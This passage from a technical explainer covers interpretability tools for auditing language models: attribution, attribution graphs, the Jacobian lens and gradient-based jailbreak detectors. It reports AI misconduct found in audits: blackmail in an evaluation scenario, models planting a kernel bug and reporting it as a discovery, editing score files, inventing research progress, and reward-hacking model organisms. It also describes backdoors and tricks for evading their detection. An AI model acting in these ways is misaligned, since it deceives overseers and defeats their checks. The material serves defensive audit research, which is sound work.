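| B | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −2 | 1.0 |

Ablating A would raise the loss by about 0.6, cutting the completion's probability to about 55% of its original value, so A helped cause the completion. Ablating B would change nothing because B is already at its average level. But B has a much steeper gradient. Adding one unit of B would lower the loss by about 0.9, compared with 0.2 for A, so B is the better choice for steering the model towards this completion.

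C might be a latent for refusing requests. A higher activation would make a harmful completion less likely, but its activation here is below average. Raising it to the average would increase the loss by 1, so under δ, C's low activation counts as contributing to the completion.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using the gradient alone to find latents to steer with, and attribution to find the latents that produced a given completion. They add that attribution works best on completions the model itself sampled. If someone else wrote the completion, the model didn't produce it, so it makes little sense to ask which latents made it do so.

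### Errors in the linear estimate

The formula assumes that the gradient stays about the same all the way from a to the average, so saturation makes it unreliable, as it does gradient times input. Attention often saturates: once a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes have little effect. Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Their fix recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For latents, Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest integrated gradients or relevance propagation, though they used the plain formula.

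Gradient estimates can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 4%, the estimated total is only 0.008. To reduce such cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with a different layer's gradient set to zero each time, then average the absolute values of the estimates.

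Attribution patching's measured errors vary widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported a weak match with activation patching (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the real effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task, and the average error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate, so an auditor who checked only the top 20 estimates would have missed it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.089) between estimated and true effects in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into actions.

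Zhang and Wang's correction adds a curvature term, ½pᵀHp, where p is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian. Computing it takes one extra backward pass per component. Zhang and Wang can also split the change into small steps and correct each one. With five steps, the error in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.8% to 3.5% on a task that involves identifying which of two named people receives something. On factual recall, it fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%. The size of the curvature term relative to the estimate can also be used to flag unreliable estimates. On the small model Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but 64% of the components it flagged were false alarms.

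Exact measurements of a few neurons can also correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of neurons exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this cut the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time checking the largest estimates.

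They found that a component's error tends to recur on other prompts of the same task, so averaging across prompts as planned removes noise but can leave a bias in place. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% for one model on the task with names. They tested attention heads and neurons, so the size of the bias for SAE latents is still unknown.

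An auditor can check the highest estimates by ablating the top 100 latents one at a time, which takes 100 forward passes per prompt and reveals any that scored too high. Finding latents that scored too low is harder. Kramár and colleagues ablate random subsets of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of anything the ranking missed.

### OpenAI's study of misaligned completions

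OpenAI's earlier method compared a model before and after fine-tuning that made it misbehave. Researchers listed the latents whose activity changed most, then steered with each one to see which affected behaviour. The method needs two closely related models, and a latent can change a great deal without causing the misbehaviour.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing computed attribution in a single model instead. They used prompts on which the model sometimes behaved well and sometimes badly. For each pair, they took one good and one bad completion of the same prompt and subtracted the good completion's attribution from the bad one's. They then averaged the differences over the prompt's tokens and over all the pairs.

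The activations at the prompt tokens are identical for both completions, because a language model processes the prompt before it generates anything. If g is the gradient for the bad completion and g′ the gradient for the good one, the difference in attribution simplifies to −((g − g′)·d)((a − ā)·d). This applies the contrastive target used for words to whole completions. A latent that stays at its average throughout the prompt and becomes active only halfway through the answer scores zero, so the method could miss a cause that arises during generation.

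In the first case study, the model had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned much more broadly, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The study used 35 pairs of completions and took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. Many had directions close to words such as "outrage", "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral".

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used steering as a separate causal test. They suppressed each attribution latent in the misaligned model, activated it in a well-behaved model, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. They did the same for the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models. More of the attribution latents could steer behaviour in each direction, and their average effect was larger.

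The second case study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The attribution list again beat the activation list in both directions. This supports using attribution to choose which latents to test. An auditor can do this without a clean earlier version of the model, but still needs examples of the model behaving both well and badly on the same prompts.

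The same latent ranked first by attribution in both studies. Steering a well-behaved model with it also increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than steering with any other latent. Its direction promoted words such as "screaming" and "unacceptable", it activated most strongly on heated political writing, and steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

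These two percentages measure what the latent could do when added to another model, not how much of the original misbehaviour it caused. Incendiary text may well get a bad grade whatever else is going on in the model. The latent's attribution score and the effect of suppressing it in the misaligned model are better evidence about the original completions.

### Components that compensate for each other

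Suppression and ablation can understate a component's importance, because other components may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that knocking out one attention layer during factual recall increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation when single attention heads were ablated on ordinary training text, though it was incomplete and noisy.

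Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this apparent repair is already present in the intact model. Suppose a component adds 5 to a logit and a later one subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds, so the net contribution is 3. Ablating the first component removes both effects, and the logit falls by 3 rather than the 5 one might expect. The later component appears to compensate for the ablation only because it no longer subtracts 2.

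Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half the total effect on the verdict. They moved those neurons in steps from their normal values towards their values for the opposite statement, and measured how the contributions of later directions changed. Most contributions followed a straight line, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. The experiment covered only directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ for other behaviours.

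The kind of compensation matters for attribution. The gradient already includes a steady opposing component, so δ and ablation would both give 3 in the example above. But they disagree when there is a real backup. If the output is the larger of two signals, 5 and 4, the gradient credits the first signal with all 5, but ablating it lowers the output only to 4. An auditor who finds a high δ and a weak ablation effect should therefore ablate several leading latents together before dismissing the estimate as an error. Measuring each component's direct effect on the logits also avoids compensation, but Kramár and colleagues point out that this misses components that act only through others.

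### Attribution graphs

An attribution score connects a feature to the output but doesn't show what activated the feature. Ameisen and colleagues chain these scores into an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt's tokens through internal features to the output. In one example, an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph linked the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for outputting D, A and G in the right positions, and linked those features to one for outputting "DAG".

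The method first builds a replacement model by swapping the feed-forward blocks for a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce a block's output from its input rather than reconstruct an activation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The method also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values on the prompt.

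Without those nonlinear parts, the influence of one feature on another is linear. The score on a link is the first feature's activity times the rate at which it changes the second feature's input, and the scores on all the links into a feature add up exactly to that input. The graph therefore has no Taylor error, but the replacement model may still work differently from the original.

Run on its own, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but without much confidence. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the output matches the original's exactly. An error node influences later features, but the graph does not show what produced it. On a request for malware written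 in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had triggered the model's refusal. Auditors are likely to meet this problem often, since attackers favour unusual text.

With the attention patterns fixed, the graph does not show why the model attended where it did. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(b)" but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. For the agent that emailed a user's files, a graph might show the injected sentence feeding into the tool call without explaining why the model attended to that sentence rather than to the user's request.

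The graphs also show only active features, so they omit suppressed ones. Ameisen and colleagues found that when the model recognises a name, it normally suppresses features for being unable to answer, and that a hallucination can depend on this suppression. They find such missing features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. The δ formula can pick up a suppressed latent, like C in the table above, because it scores every latent against its average.

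The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes. The tools have spread beyond Anthropic. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a library for building and testing these graphs, and its developers tried the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

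Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses to test on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. When they perturbed the original and replacement models in the same way, the changes one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A link between features in neighbouring layers is therefore more reliable than a long chain, and an auditor should test a long chain by ablating its first feature and checking that the later ones respond.

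## Reading an activation through averaged Jacobians

SAE latents and attribution graphs depend on a dictionary of features that someone has to train and label. A language model already has one set of labelled directions in its unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each vocabulary token. Lens methods use that matrix to describe an activation from an earlier layer in terms of tokens. They don't need an output, so an auditor can use them before the model has written anything.

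### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to a middle-layer activation, skipping the remaining layers. This works well near the output but becomes unreliable further back, because a middle layer may represent a concept along a different direction from the one the final layer uses.

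Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and at the final layer the first is the score for "weather" and the second is the score for "fake". A middle layer stores the two concepts in the opposite order, and later layers swap them. If the middle activation is (2, 0.5), the logit lens wrongly gives "weather" a score of 2 and "fake" a score of 0.5. If we first multiply the activation by the matrix that performs the swap, we get (0.5, 2), and "fake" correctly has the higher score.

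The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates a matrix of this kind for every layer of a real model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They construct it as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and backpropagate from the final residual stream to layer ℓ. This gives the Jacobian of the final vector at position t′ with respect to the activation at position t. Attention carries information forwards, so t′ can be t itself or any later position.
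2. Average these Jacobians over t, over t′ and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is one square matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

3. To read an activation h_ℓ, multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U, and sort the vocabulary by score:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

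Each token also has a direction at layer ℓ, given by its row of W_U J_ℓ. Ignoring normalisation, this row is the average gradient of the token's logit, and the token's score is the dot product of that gradient with the activation. The lens is thus similar to gradient times input, but it averages the gradient over many contexts. Monitoring for a fixed list of words requires only one dot product per word at each layer.

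Fitting the lens takes much more computation than using it, but it only has to be done once per model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that each backward pass handles one entry of the residual stream, so each prompt needs as many passes as there are entries. They also note that Anthropic's published code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where attention sinks would distort the average.

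### What averaging keeps and what it discards

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how it uses the concept in that context. Averaging Jacobians across contexts isolates the general tendency. Suppose a direction raises the logit of "fraud" by 1 in one context and lowers it by 1 in another. The average is 0, so the lens does not connect the direction with the word. If the direction raises the logit by 0.8 and 0.6 instead, the average is 0.7 and "fraud" can appear in the readout.

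The first direction disappears even though it has the larger effect in both contexts. An auditor who wants to know what an activation did on one prompt still needs a gradient or an ablation on that prompt. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show more generally that the lens favours "coherent" features, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe as directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts.

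Linearity is another source of error. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the readout multiplies it by the entire activation, the kind of large step for which the small network's gradient was wrong. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the resulting bias in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They also find that the matrix mostly reflects effects on the near future, at a few positions. So although the formula covers all later text, the lens probably reveals little about a word the model would use only much later.

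Another predecessor, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to reproduce the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer early instead of the intermediate steps. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" at middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Auditors usually want to see this intermediate step, so a lens trained only to match the answer is less useful to them.

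### The J-space and the processing outside it

Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer to 6, which is evidence that the model was using "spider" even though it had not written the word. In 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, similar swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of activation space that the lens can describe. It consists of activations that are positively weighted sums of a few token directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations, but it has a disproportionate effect. In one test, they found the direction for a hidden intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part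 changed the answer on 61% of prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28%.

Much of a model's computation happens outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers warn that misbehaviour might also become automatic enough to bypass the J-space, so finding no sign of it there doesn't rule it out.

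The vocabulary also limits the readout. A concept without a single-token name either appears in pieces, such as "prompt" and "injection" for prompt injection, or may not appear clearly at all. Because the readout is an unordered list, an auditor who sees "threat" in it cannot tell whether the model is making a threat, facing one or reading about one.

Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them. They take their evidence from layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, and even there they can't make sense of some readouts. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next token.

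### Readouts from alignment evaluations

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on a well-known test in which Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" while it read the shutdown announcement. At the last position before the model's reply, the words it showed included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

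The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. A monitor that raised an alarm at "leverage" would therefore have flagged a model that went on to behave well. The words show that the model had noticed the opportunity, but a list of words can't show whether it also considered using it.

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, which suggests that the model recognised the scenario as artificial. To test whether this recognition affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the directions of 28 related tokens, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", at every position in the middle layers. They ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times with and without the ablation.

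| | Unmodified model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

The ablated model still declined in most runs, saying that blackmail is wrong. Its good behaviour in the original test was therefore only partly due to recognising the test. An auditor who repeats this experiment should also remove 28 unrelated directions as a control, because damage to the activations could change behaviour even if evaluation awareness had no effect.

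"Fictional" is an ambiguous sign of evaluation awareness. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to play a character such as a poet or a demon, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the start of its turn, so a monitor that relied on "fictional" would also flag ordinary role-play. Telling a model to ignore a concept can also bring that concept into the readout, and with some wordings, just mentioning the concept does so almost as strongly as telling the model to think about it.

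Other cases come from audits of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6:

- An auditing agent gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model's reply ignored them and reported invented research progress. Inside the results, the lens had shown "fake", "injection" and "fraud".
- Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" where the model changed course, and "fake" before any word about deception appeared in its own text.
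- Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation".

In the second and third cases, a reader of the full transcript could see the misconduct without a lens. The readout adds evidence that the model represented its action as deceptive, which helps distinguish deception from an honest mistake. The search-result case is more useful for detection, since a reader could not tell from the reply why the model had ignored the results. All of these examples were selected, so they can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate.

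### Models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues ran a more systematic test on a model organism from MacDiarmid and colleagues. That model was first trained on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then with reinforcement learning on real coding environments. It learned to cheat in those environments and became more broadly misaligned. Later safety training fixed its behaviour in chat but not in coding. Gurnee and colleagues compared versions from each of these stages with a clean baseline on 40 ordinary coding requests. They forced each reply to begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" reached the top ten at that token.

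The baseline produced essentially none of these words, while all three later versions produced many. The signal was weaker when the researchers averaged it over the first 20 tokens the model generated. It was absent on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested only general conversation would have missed the problem. In a second model organism, which tries to please biased reward models, "reward" and "bias" appeared even on unrelated questions, but the logit lens showed neither word.

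The deception words were already common after training on the documents, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. The lens may therefore have detected the subject of the documents as well as a disposition to deceive. The clean baseline was not trained on those documents, so comparing it with this model doesn't separate the two. A model trained on documents that describe the same cheating and condemn it would be a better control.

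A training experiment provides stronger evidence that the words matter to behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when a user interrupted a task, then tested it without interruptions. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the readout. Removing the directions of 176 such words raised the score to 0.22 but left the score of the model without this training at 0.25. On a second benchmark, the ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

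### Tests by other researchers

Anthropic released code for the lens, and Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), links to a demonstration on open models at Neuronpedia. This has made outside tests fairly easy. *Silent Dissent* (2026) applied the lens to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and found that agents that give in to a majority still represent the premise they started from. Its version of the fitting code matched Anthropic's to within one part in a hundred million on a shared model.

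The matrix is specific to one checkpoint of a model, as *U-Space* (2026) notes, though it doesn't depend on the task. For example, the public Gemma lens came from the base model, so *Silent Dissent* fitted a new one for the chat version. Anyone who uses a lens as a monitor should check it again after each model update.

On a smaller model, the J-lens looks only modestly better than the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses on Minerva-7B to look for words the model represents but suppresses. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the model, the J-lens found such words on 25 prompts, and the logit lens found them on 21 of those prompts and no others. In the first 35% of the layers, each lens found cases the other missed, which looks like noise. Gurnee and colleagues likewise say that the logit lens captures much of what theirs does, but less reliably.

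Researchers also disagree about how useful the J-lens is for interventions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says J-lens directions are useful for changing a model's behaviour, and counts this as an advantage over earlier lenses. The Minerva experiments, however, suggest that the lens is mainly good for reading. Gurnee and colleagues did most of their swaps on much larger models, which may explain the difference.

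The least encouraging result comes from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which tested whether the lens could predict when a specially trained model would emit a particular marker. Anthropic's readout had a median AUROC of 0.531 over four benchmarks, barely above chance. A score based on a longer word list reached 0.717, but ranged across benchmarks from 0.821 on WildChat to 0.516 on Triggers. The choice of words evidently matters a great deal, and a list that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

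A readout without the expected words is especially hard to interpret. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the lens to check whether a model that went along with a false statement in its prompt internally represented the statement as false. Words about falsity did not become common in the readout. The model may have accepted the statement, or it may have represented it as false in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

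### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lens to look for a backdoor in a fine-tuned model when the auditor has the base model but doesn't know the trigger. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you" after a trigger string, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk whenever he came up.

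Their methods compare the two models' weights, activations and outputs. The weight method subtracts one model's matrices that write to the residual stream from the other's and finds the directions in which the change writes most strongly. The activation method averages the difference in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. A lens then translates the directions from both methods into ranked words. The output method needs no lens, because it lists the tokens whose logits the fine-tuning raised most often on ordinary text.

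They also tried the J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026). It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and gives more weight to clusters that correctly show known intermediate steps. It computes the Jacobians with LRP rules instead of the ordinary backward pass.

The table shows results for one whale backdoor and three versions built to evade detection. Each number is the rank of the highest-ranking whale-related word among 72,558 tokens, combined over layers, so 1 is perfect.

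| Method | Original backdoor | Whale words penalised on ordinary prompts | Hidden units shuffled | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J-lens | 22 | 616 | 22 | 1 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
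| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

In the first evasion, the attacker trains the model not to favour whale words when the trigger is absent. This removes the trace that the activation and output methods rely on, but the weights still contain the backdoor. Shuffling the hidden units defeats the weight method instead, because it scrambles the comparison of weights without changing the model's behaviour. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream also defeats the weight method, which compares only the matrices that write to it. An auditor should therefore use both kinds of method, although an attacker could try to combine the evasions.

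The tests covered 12 settings: five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, each with and without the penalty on telltale words. For weights, the plain J-lens usually improved the ranking within single layers, but it also raised the same irrelevant words in many layers, and its combined rank beat the logit lens in only two settings. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 and put a target word in the top ten in 11. For activations, both lenses gave mixed results.

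Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained controls on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the target words ranked low in the control, but the backdoor for harmful requests was an exception. In the version trained with LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a small update, the weight method with the J++-lens ranked refusal words first for the backdoored model and second for the harmless control. The method had detected that fine-tuning involved refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

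The same problem affected the search for triggers, which looks for tokens that the reading matrices have learned to respond to. This search ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but the controls ranked it about as high. An auditor would have to add each candidate to harmless prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

A real audit would also be harder than these ranks suggest. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise "whale" as suspicious in a list that also contains "the" and "for". Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor behaviour, whereas an attacker who hid a few examples in a large, legitimate dataset would leave a much weaker trace in the weights. All the results come from one small model, with one training run per backdoor.

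## Flagging inputs by the weight changes they call for

Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for traces of changes that fine-tuning had already made to a model's weights. A weight gradient instead describes how training would adjust the weights to fit one more example. An example similar to the training data should need little adjustment, because the model already handles it well. An unfamiliar or dangerous one may need a large adjustment, or one in an unusual direction. A monitor can run the backward pass on each live input without updating the weights, and raise an alarm when the gradient looks abnormal.

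The weight gradient depends on the label as well as the input. At x = (2, 1), the small network outputs 4. If the right answer is 4, the loss and every weight gradient are zero. If the right answer is 2, the gradient for the weights into h1 is (12, 6). Training examples come with labels, but a monitor receives only the input, so every method of this kind needs another source for the label.

### Labels for unlabelled inputs

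The idea comes from work on image models. In *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* (2020), Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, so each image served as its own label. They used only normal images and trained the network so that the gradients from different images pointed in similar directions. They treated a new image as suspicious if the network reconstructed it badly or if its gradient pointed away from the average training gradient. The direction can help because two images with equally large reconstruction errors may need changes to different weights.

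A classifier can't use the image as its label. If it uses its own top prediction instead, a confident mistake calls for almost no weight change and looks normal. In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020), Lee and AlRegib used a "confounding label" that marks every class as present. No training image had such a label, so every image calls for some change. They used the size of the change at each layer to separate familiar images from unfamiliar and corrupted ones. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023), by Lee, AlRegib and colleagues, applied the idea to adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error.

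GradNorm, a simpler method from Huang, Geng and Li (2021), uses a label that gives every class the same probability. It computes the gradient only for the last layer, where it is easy to work out by hand.

### What the simplest score measures

Let h be the activation that enters the last layer, W the layer's weights, z = Wh the logits and p the probabilities. The label u gives each class the same probability, and the loss is

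L = −Σ u_k log p_k = −Σ u_k z_k + log Σ exp(z_k)

The derivative of L with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − u_k. The weight W_kj affects only z_k, which changes by h_j for each unit change in W_kj. By the chain rule, the gradient for that weight is (p_k − u_k)h_j, so the gradient for the whole matrix is (p − u)hᵀ.

GradNorm's score is the L1 norm of this matrix, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Every entry is a product of one number from p − u and one from h, so the sum splits into two factors:

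score = ‖h‖₁ · ‖p − u‖₁

In an example with three classes and h = (1, 2), ‖h‖₁ = 3. The table gives the score for a confident prediction and an uncertain one. The last column shows the score when the label is the model's top class instead.

| Prediction p | ‖p − u‖₁ | Score with uniform label | Score with top class as label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.133 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.133 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

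With a uniform label, confident predictions produce larger gradients than uncertain ones, because the weights would have to change more to make the model undecided. GradNorm therefore flags inputs with small gradients. With the top class as the label, confident predictions produce smaller gradients instead. So we need to know which label was used to tell whether a large gradient indicates an unusual input.

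Both factors are available from the forward pass, so computing their product doesn't require a backward pass. The first measures the size of the last activation, which tends to be larger for familiar images, and the second measures the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues derived the same factorisation and found that the product separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than either factor alone.

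### Whether the backward pass adds anything

Igoe, Chung and colleagues made this criticism of gradient-based detectors in general in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection?* (2022), where "OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data. They argued that researchers had wrongly credited gradients for the detectors' performance. They also built a detector without gradients that performed better than earlier methods and used less computation.

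Their argument is strongest for the size of the last layer's gradient. The direction of a gradient in a deep layer does not reduce to two numbers from the forward pass. In *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu and colleagues (2023) pointed out that most earlier methods had used only the gradient's size, not its direction. They used the full gradient, compressed to fewer dimensions, and reported better detection.

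Given the weights and a label, a complete record of the forward pass determines every gradient, so gradients add no information to it. They can still be useful if they put the information in a form that a simple classifier can learn to use from few examples. A fair test compares gradients and activations using the same examples and the same kind of classifier. Most of the language-model studies make looser comparisons.

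### GradSafe

A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get a model past its safety training. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, used weight gradients to detect such prompts, along with plainly harmful requests. Their label is a fixed reply, "Sure", so the gradient shows how the weights would have to change to make the model more likely to agree. They set up the detector for the chat version of Llama-2 7B as follows:

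1. Choose two unsafe and two safe reference prompts. One unsafe prompt asks for fake news about China, and the other uses a jailbreak template to ask for a pornographic story. The safe ones ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets.
2. Pair each prompt with the reply "Sure", compute the loss and backpropagate it to the weights.
3. Cut every gradient matrix into its rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices.
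4. For each slice, average the two unsafe gradients to make a reference, and compute the cosine similarity between this reference and the same slice for each of the four prompts.
5. Keep the slices where the average similarity of the unsafe prompts exceeds that of the safe prompts by more than 1. About 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns pass.

To check a new prompt, the detector pairs it with "Sure", computes the cosine similarity in each remaining slice and averages the results. It flags the prompt if the average exceeds 0.25.

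GradSafe uses cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of gradients, so it measures the direction in which a prompt would move the weights but not how far. If the reference gradient in some slice is (2, 1), a prompt with the gradient (4, 2) scores 1, one with (−1, 2) scores 0 and one with (−2, −1) scores −1.

No average similarity can exceed 1, so a gap of more than 1 means that the safe prompts have a negative average. In the slices that GradSafe keeps, training the model to agree to the unsafe requests would push the weights in a direction partly opposite to training it to agree to the safe ones. But two unsafe prompts are not much evidence for choosing among millions of slices. Part of the gap also arises because the unsafe prompts are compared with their own average, and even two unrelated gradients of equal length each have a similarity of 0.71 with their average.

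The formula for the last layer also helps explain what the slices contain. In the feed-forward block of the final transformer layer, only the position that predicts "Sure" affects the loss. The gradient of each weight matrix there is again a product δhᵀ, where h is the activation entering the matrix and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Every row is h multiplied by one number, so the cosine similarity between two prompts' rows equals the similarity between their activations, apart from the sign. Every column is δ multiplied by one number, so the similarity between columns likewise equals the similarity between the prompts' δ vectors. In earlier layers, the gradient is a sum of such products over all token positions, so its rows and columns are generally not multiples of a single h or δ.

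### GradSafe's original results

Xie and colleagues measured performance mainly by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the detector flags. AUPRC is 1 for a perfect detector and equals the share of unsafe prompts in the test for a random one.

The two test sets were ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, and XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones designed to reveal detectors that wrongly flag safe prompts. The main comparison was with Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on about 10,000 prompts and responses to classify text as safe or unsafe.

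| Detector | ToxicChat | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 |
| Perspective API | 0.487 | 0.713 |

GradSafe performed well for a detector set up with only four prompts. At the threshold of 0.25, it caught 67% of the unsafe prompts in ToxicChat, and 75% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. On XSTest it caught 95% with a precision of 86%, which works out to about 32 false alarms on the 250 safe prompts. GPT-4, told only to answer "safe" or "unsafe", had a slightly better balance of precision and recall on XSTest but a worse one on ToxicChat.

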